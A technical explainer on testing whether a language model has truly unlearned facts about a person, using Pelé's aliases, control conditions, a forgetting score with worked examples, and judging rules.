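An engineer could test any of these methods, including a filter, in the following way. Pelé again serves as the example.

1. **Collect the names.** Take aliases from Wikidata and Wikipedia redirects, ask the model for more, and remove by hand those that mean someone else. Sort them into spelling variants and other scripts ("Pele", "Пеле"), full and partial birth names, and nicknames ("Dico"). Add several descriptions and clues that run through another entity, such as his club, Santos.
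2. **Choose the facts.** Use facts that are hard to guess or infer, such as his father's nickname. For each name, keep only the questions that the untouched model answers correctly under that name. Then ask the untouched model again and use the second score as the baseline, because some of the first answers will have been lucky.
3. **Hold some names back.** Use some names in the removal and keep others only for testing. Hold back whole types, such as all nicknames, because success on "Pele" after training on "Pelé" is not very informative.
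4. **Run the method and the controls.** Ask the same questions of the unlearned model and of the controls in the table below, once with an immediate answer and once after written reasoning.

| Control | Example | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | Same questions, same wording | Knowledge under each name before removal |
| Invented name | "Edson Almeida do Nascimento" | Guessing from the sound of the name |
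| Same method, unrelated target | A model that unlearned a chemist | General damage from the method |
| Namesake | Abedi Pele, a Ghanaian footballer | Damage to people who share the name |
| Neighbour | Garrincha, or the club Santos | Damage to related knowledge |
| Mixed question | One about Pelé and one about Garrincha | Whether the model still answers the permitted part |

The last control adapts a probe from *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*. The probe's prompt includes a hint about the target and an instruction to answer only a question about someone else.

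For each name, the score is the share of the model's advantage over guessing that the method removed:

F = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − accuracy from guessing)

Suppose guessing gets 10 per cent of answers right. Under "Pelé", accuracy falls from 80 to 15 per cent, so F = 65/70, or 0.93. Under "Edson Arantes do Nascimento", it falls from 60 to 45 per cent, so F = 15/50, or 0.30. Alias transfer is the second F divided by the first, about 0.32.

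The same formula measures collateral loss, the forgetting of facts about people who were not targeted. If accuracy on Garrincha and other neighbours falls from 70 to 56 per cent, and the guessing rate stays the same, the loss is 14/60, or 0.23. Most of the forgetting under the birth name would then be collateral. Subtracting the collateral loss leaves a targeted effect of only 0.07 under the birth name, compared with 0.70 under "Pelé".

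The engineer should report F for each type of name, the result for the worst single name, and the share of facts that the model produced under at least one name, rather than use the average over all names as the main result. That share rises with the number of names tried, even for a model that only guesses, so the control that unlearned an unrelated target needs the same number of attempts.

A judge should accept the right answer in any form and separate the old answer from refusals, wrong answers and gibberish. More sensitive rules are useful as a second measure, but they can mislead. In ERUF's evaluation, a fact counted as recovered if the reply contained any known name for the target or enough associated keywords, or if the model gave enough probability to associated words. By that rule, "I don't know who Dico is" would count as recovery. On alias prompts, the ReGLU model named the target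 in 37 per cent of its replies, but the combined rule counted 94 per cent as recovered.

If other people will have access to the weights, the engineer should briefly retrain the model on facts about other footballers and repeat the test under every name, because the removed fact may return under "Edson" but not under "Pelé".
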